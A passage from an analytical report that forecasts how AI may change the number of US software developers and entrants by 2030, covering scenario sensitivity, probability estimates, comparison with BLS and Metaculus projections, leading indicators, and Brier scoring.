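In the few-beginners scenario, the number of beginners hired falls by 71 per cent, but the total number of developers falls by only 2 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that AI had hardly affected the occupation.

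### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows where better evidence would help. The table starts from the few beginners scenario.

| Change | Developers in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,683,000 | |
| 30,000 more entrants each year | 1,796,000 | +113,000 |
| 30,000 fewer entrants each year | 1,570,000 | −113,000 |
| 3% leave each year | 1,749,000 | +66,000 |
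| 8% leave each year | 1,438,000 | −245,000 |
| Entry falls to 45,000 two years earlier | 1,647,000 | −36,000 |

The exit rate affects the stock of programmers most, because it applies to 1.7 million people while the entry assumption applies to fewer than 100,000. Raising the exit rate by one percentage point has the same effect by 2030 as reducing the number of entrants by 17,000 a year. Forecasts that cover only junior hiring therefore leave out the larger risk to the stock, that companies start dismissing experienced staff.

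The number of entrants depends most on demand. In the assistant scenario, employers need about 125,000 entrants a year at an elasticity of 1.5, 69,000 at 1, and only 19,000 at 0.5, even without any layoffs. Each 1 per cent change in the number of developers employers want in 2030 changes yearly entry by about 4,600, or almost 5 per cent of the official flow.

The government's revisions to its projections show the same magnification. Between the last two editions, the projected number of developers at the end of the decade fell by 3.5 per cent, while projected yearly openings fell by 17 per cent, from 115,200 (the figure O*NET OnLine still lists) to 95,300. A school that plans its intake from openings has to expect much larger revisions than an employer who looks at the total number of developers.

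The training lag matters least before 2030. In the assistant scenario, avoiding the shortage of graduates would add only about 18,000 developers by the end of the forecast.

### Attaching probabilities

The replacement scenario requires AI to become able to do most software work by about 2028 and employers to cut staff within the following two years. If the first has a 60 per cent chance, and the second has a 50 per cent chance given the first, the scenario is 30 per cent likely. The 60 and 50 per cent figures are judgements, but estimating them separately shows where a sceptic and an enthusiast disagree.

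Forecasters may disagree mostly about how employers will respond. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists and highly accurate forecasters in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The experts' predictions differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. If the chance that employers cut staff quickly is anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, the probability of replacement ranges from 12 to 48 per cent.

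Forecasts of AI's abilities can't settle that question. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point and still employ all its engineers. Similarly, an accounting firm might rather lose half its clerks than all its computers, yet keep both because it doesn't have to choose.

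The remaining 70 per cent is split between the "few beginners" scenario, at 40 per cent, and the "assistant" scenario, at 30 per cent. Current evidence favours "few beginners", since Tech Times UK reports that senior and AI-related jobs are leading the recovery in software listings.

### What past errors say about the ranges

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with the results. Todd had predicted that AI would score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. This was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53 per cent a year earlier. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, and models reached that level in April. However, most also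 predicted correctly that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite, with four misses among its first five settled predictions. The misses include claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so it can't represent forecasters in general. Still, the two records are fairly compatible. People have underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests, while some of the best-known predictions about replacing workers came too early.

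So a forecaster should allow for AI arriving sooner than expected without assuming that layoffs will follow at the same speed. If the faster phase of the replacement scenario starts a year earlier, 1.10 million developers remain in 2030 instead of 1.20 million, which is within a band of 20 per cent either side of that scenario. For the other two scenarios, a band of 8 per cent either side is slightly more than enough to cover an error of 30,000 entrants a year.

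If each scenario's probability is spread evenly across its band, the combined forecast for 2030 has a median of 1.68 million developers. There is a 50 per cent chance of a number between 1.36 and 1.81 million, and an 80 per cent chance of one between 1.12 and 1.96 million.

The range for entrants has to be wider still, because bootcamps' projections of their own graduates were 35 per cent too high on average. Allowing 35 per cent either side of each scenario gives a median of 45,000 entrants in 2030 and an 80 per cent range from 9,000 to 130,000. A range that wide is uncomfortable for a school planning its next lease, but a narrower one would imply more accuracy than schools achieved when projecting their own graduate numbers.

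Widening a forecast's range doesn't correct an error that always goes in the same direction, so a forecaster who builds an estimate from schools' plans should first divide the planned number of graduates by 1.35. A plan for 10,000 graduates then becomes an estimate of about 7,400.

### Comparison with published projections

| Forecast of developers in 2030 | Median or single figure | Middle half of the range |
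|---|---|---|
| Official projection, halfway to 2035 | +5% | Not given |
| Metaculus, 5 December 2026 | −7% | −22% to +5% |
| The three scenarios combined | −2% | −21% to +6% |

The official figure is higher because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. The bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It could build in faster productivity growth, but it has no data on which industries would benefit. Its projection is best read as a forecast for a world in which AI has effects similar to those of earlier software.

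Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines the predictions of 45 people for 2030. Its range is close to that of the three scenarios, but this is weak confirmation because both rest on judgements about the same news. The medians differ because the forecasters give more weight to moderate cuts, which fall between the "few beginners" scenario, with no layoffs, and the "replacement" scenario, with a great many. A good starting point for a fourth scenario would be "few beginners" with 6 per cent of developers leaving each year instead of 4 per cent, which would make the total fall by 9 per cent.

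The forecasts have also become less pessimistic. In Metaculus' first round, forecasters expected the most exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2 per cent by 2035, with developers, financial specialists and sales representatives losing most. By December 2026 the median forecasts for those three occupations averaged a 9.6 per cent decline. AI improved quickly in the meantime, so forecasters may have become more doubtful that greater AI ability leads to job losses. Different people may also have joined, and a few dozen forecasters can move a median a long way.

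Metaculus forecasters expect developers' median hourly pay to be about 4 per cent higher in 2030, even though they expect fewer jobs. This would fit the few-beginners scenario, because removing the lowest-paid people from an occupation raises its median pay even if nobody gets a rise.

None of these forecasts isolates AI's effect. For total American employment in 2030, the median Metaculus forecast is 0.9 per cent below the 2025 level, but 0.9 per cent above it if AI stopped improving. The same pair of questions about developers would be more useful here. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions of this kind among the remaining challenges.

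### Indicators to watch

| Indicator | Release | Points to assistant | Points to few beginners | Points to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official count of developers | Each spring, for the previous May | Up 2% or more in a year | Little change | Down 3% or more |
| Payroll gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, 19% in June 2026 | Irregular, last updated in August 2026 | Below 15% | Above 25%, with older workers unaffected | Older workers' employment falls too |
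| Software postings on Indeed, by seniority | Throughout the year | Entry-level postings grow faster than senior ones | Senior postings grow, entry-level ones fall | Both fall for six months |
| Business spending on software | Quarterly, with the GDP figures | Grows faster, along with developers' employment | Grows while junior hiring falls | Grows slowly, or grows while developers' employment falls |
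| AI's success rate on freelance projects, 41% in November 2026 | With major new models | Stalls near 50% | Rises steadily | Passes 80% by the end of 2027 |

The thresholds are rough, and the last row concerns only what AI can do. An 80 per cent success rate should raise the 60 per cent chance that AI will be capable enough, but not the 50 per cent chance that employers will then cut staff.

The first official count that can distinguish between the scenarios is the one for May 2027, due in spring 2028. Suppose it shows a fall of at least 3 per cent. A forecaster might put the chance of this at 2 per cent in the assistant scenario, 15 per cent with few beginners and 70 per cent with replacement. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent, then rescaling the results to add up to 100, gives updated probabilities of 2, 22 and 76 per cent. Writing down the three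 chances before the figure comes out prevents the forecaster from explaining it away afterwards.

College enrolment is not in the table because students who start a degree in autumn 2027 will graduate too late to affect a forecast for 2030. Enrolment would be one of the best indicators for a forecast to 2035.

### Scoring the forecast

A forecast can be scored only if its question names a data source and a date. Asterisk's *AI Isn’t Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*, for example, asks how much employment in computer and mathematical occupations would change between 2023 and 2025 in the government's annual wage survey. The equivalent question for developers is how much the survey's count will change between May 2025 and May 2030. The survey leaves out the self-employed and gives 1,687,890 developers for 2025, about 30,000 fewer than the projections do, so it is safer to score the percentage change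 than the total. The question also needs a rule for new job classifications, such as Metaculus's, which converts later figures to the 2025 definitions.

The scenarios overlap, so the outcomes need clear boundaries. The combined forecast gives a 27 per cent chance of growth above 5 per cent, a 30 per cent chance of a fall of more than 15 per cent, and a 43 per cent chance of something in between. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds up the squared errors of these probabilities, counting the outcome that happened as 1 and the others as 0.

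| Forecast | Growth above 5% | In between | Fall of more than 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three scenarios combined | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| One-third on each outcome | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% on "in between", 5% on each of the others | 1.72 | 0.02 | 1.72 |

The combined forecast beats an even guess of one-third for each outcome only if the middle outcome occurs, and then only slightly. A forecaster with better evidence should be willing to move further from one-third each and risk a worse score. One result isn't enough to tell skill from luck, so it makes sense to score a forecast for each year from 2027 as well.

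Entrants are harder to score because nobody counts them directly. The formula estimates them by subtracting the part of last year's stock that remained from this year's stock. A 1 per cent error in one count is about 17,000 people, or 18 per cent of a normal year's entrants. Averaged over four years, the same error is only about 4,000 people a year, so the average for 2027 to 2030 is worth scoring, but not the individual years.

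The exit rate also needs its own score. In the few beginners scenario, an extra 30,000 entrants a year would almost cancel out an exit rate 1.8 percentage points higher. The forecast total for 2030 would be almost exactly right, even though far more beginners had found work and far more experienced developers had lost it than the scenario assumed.
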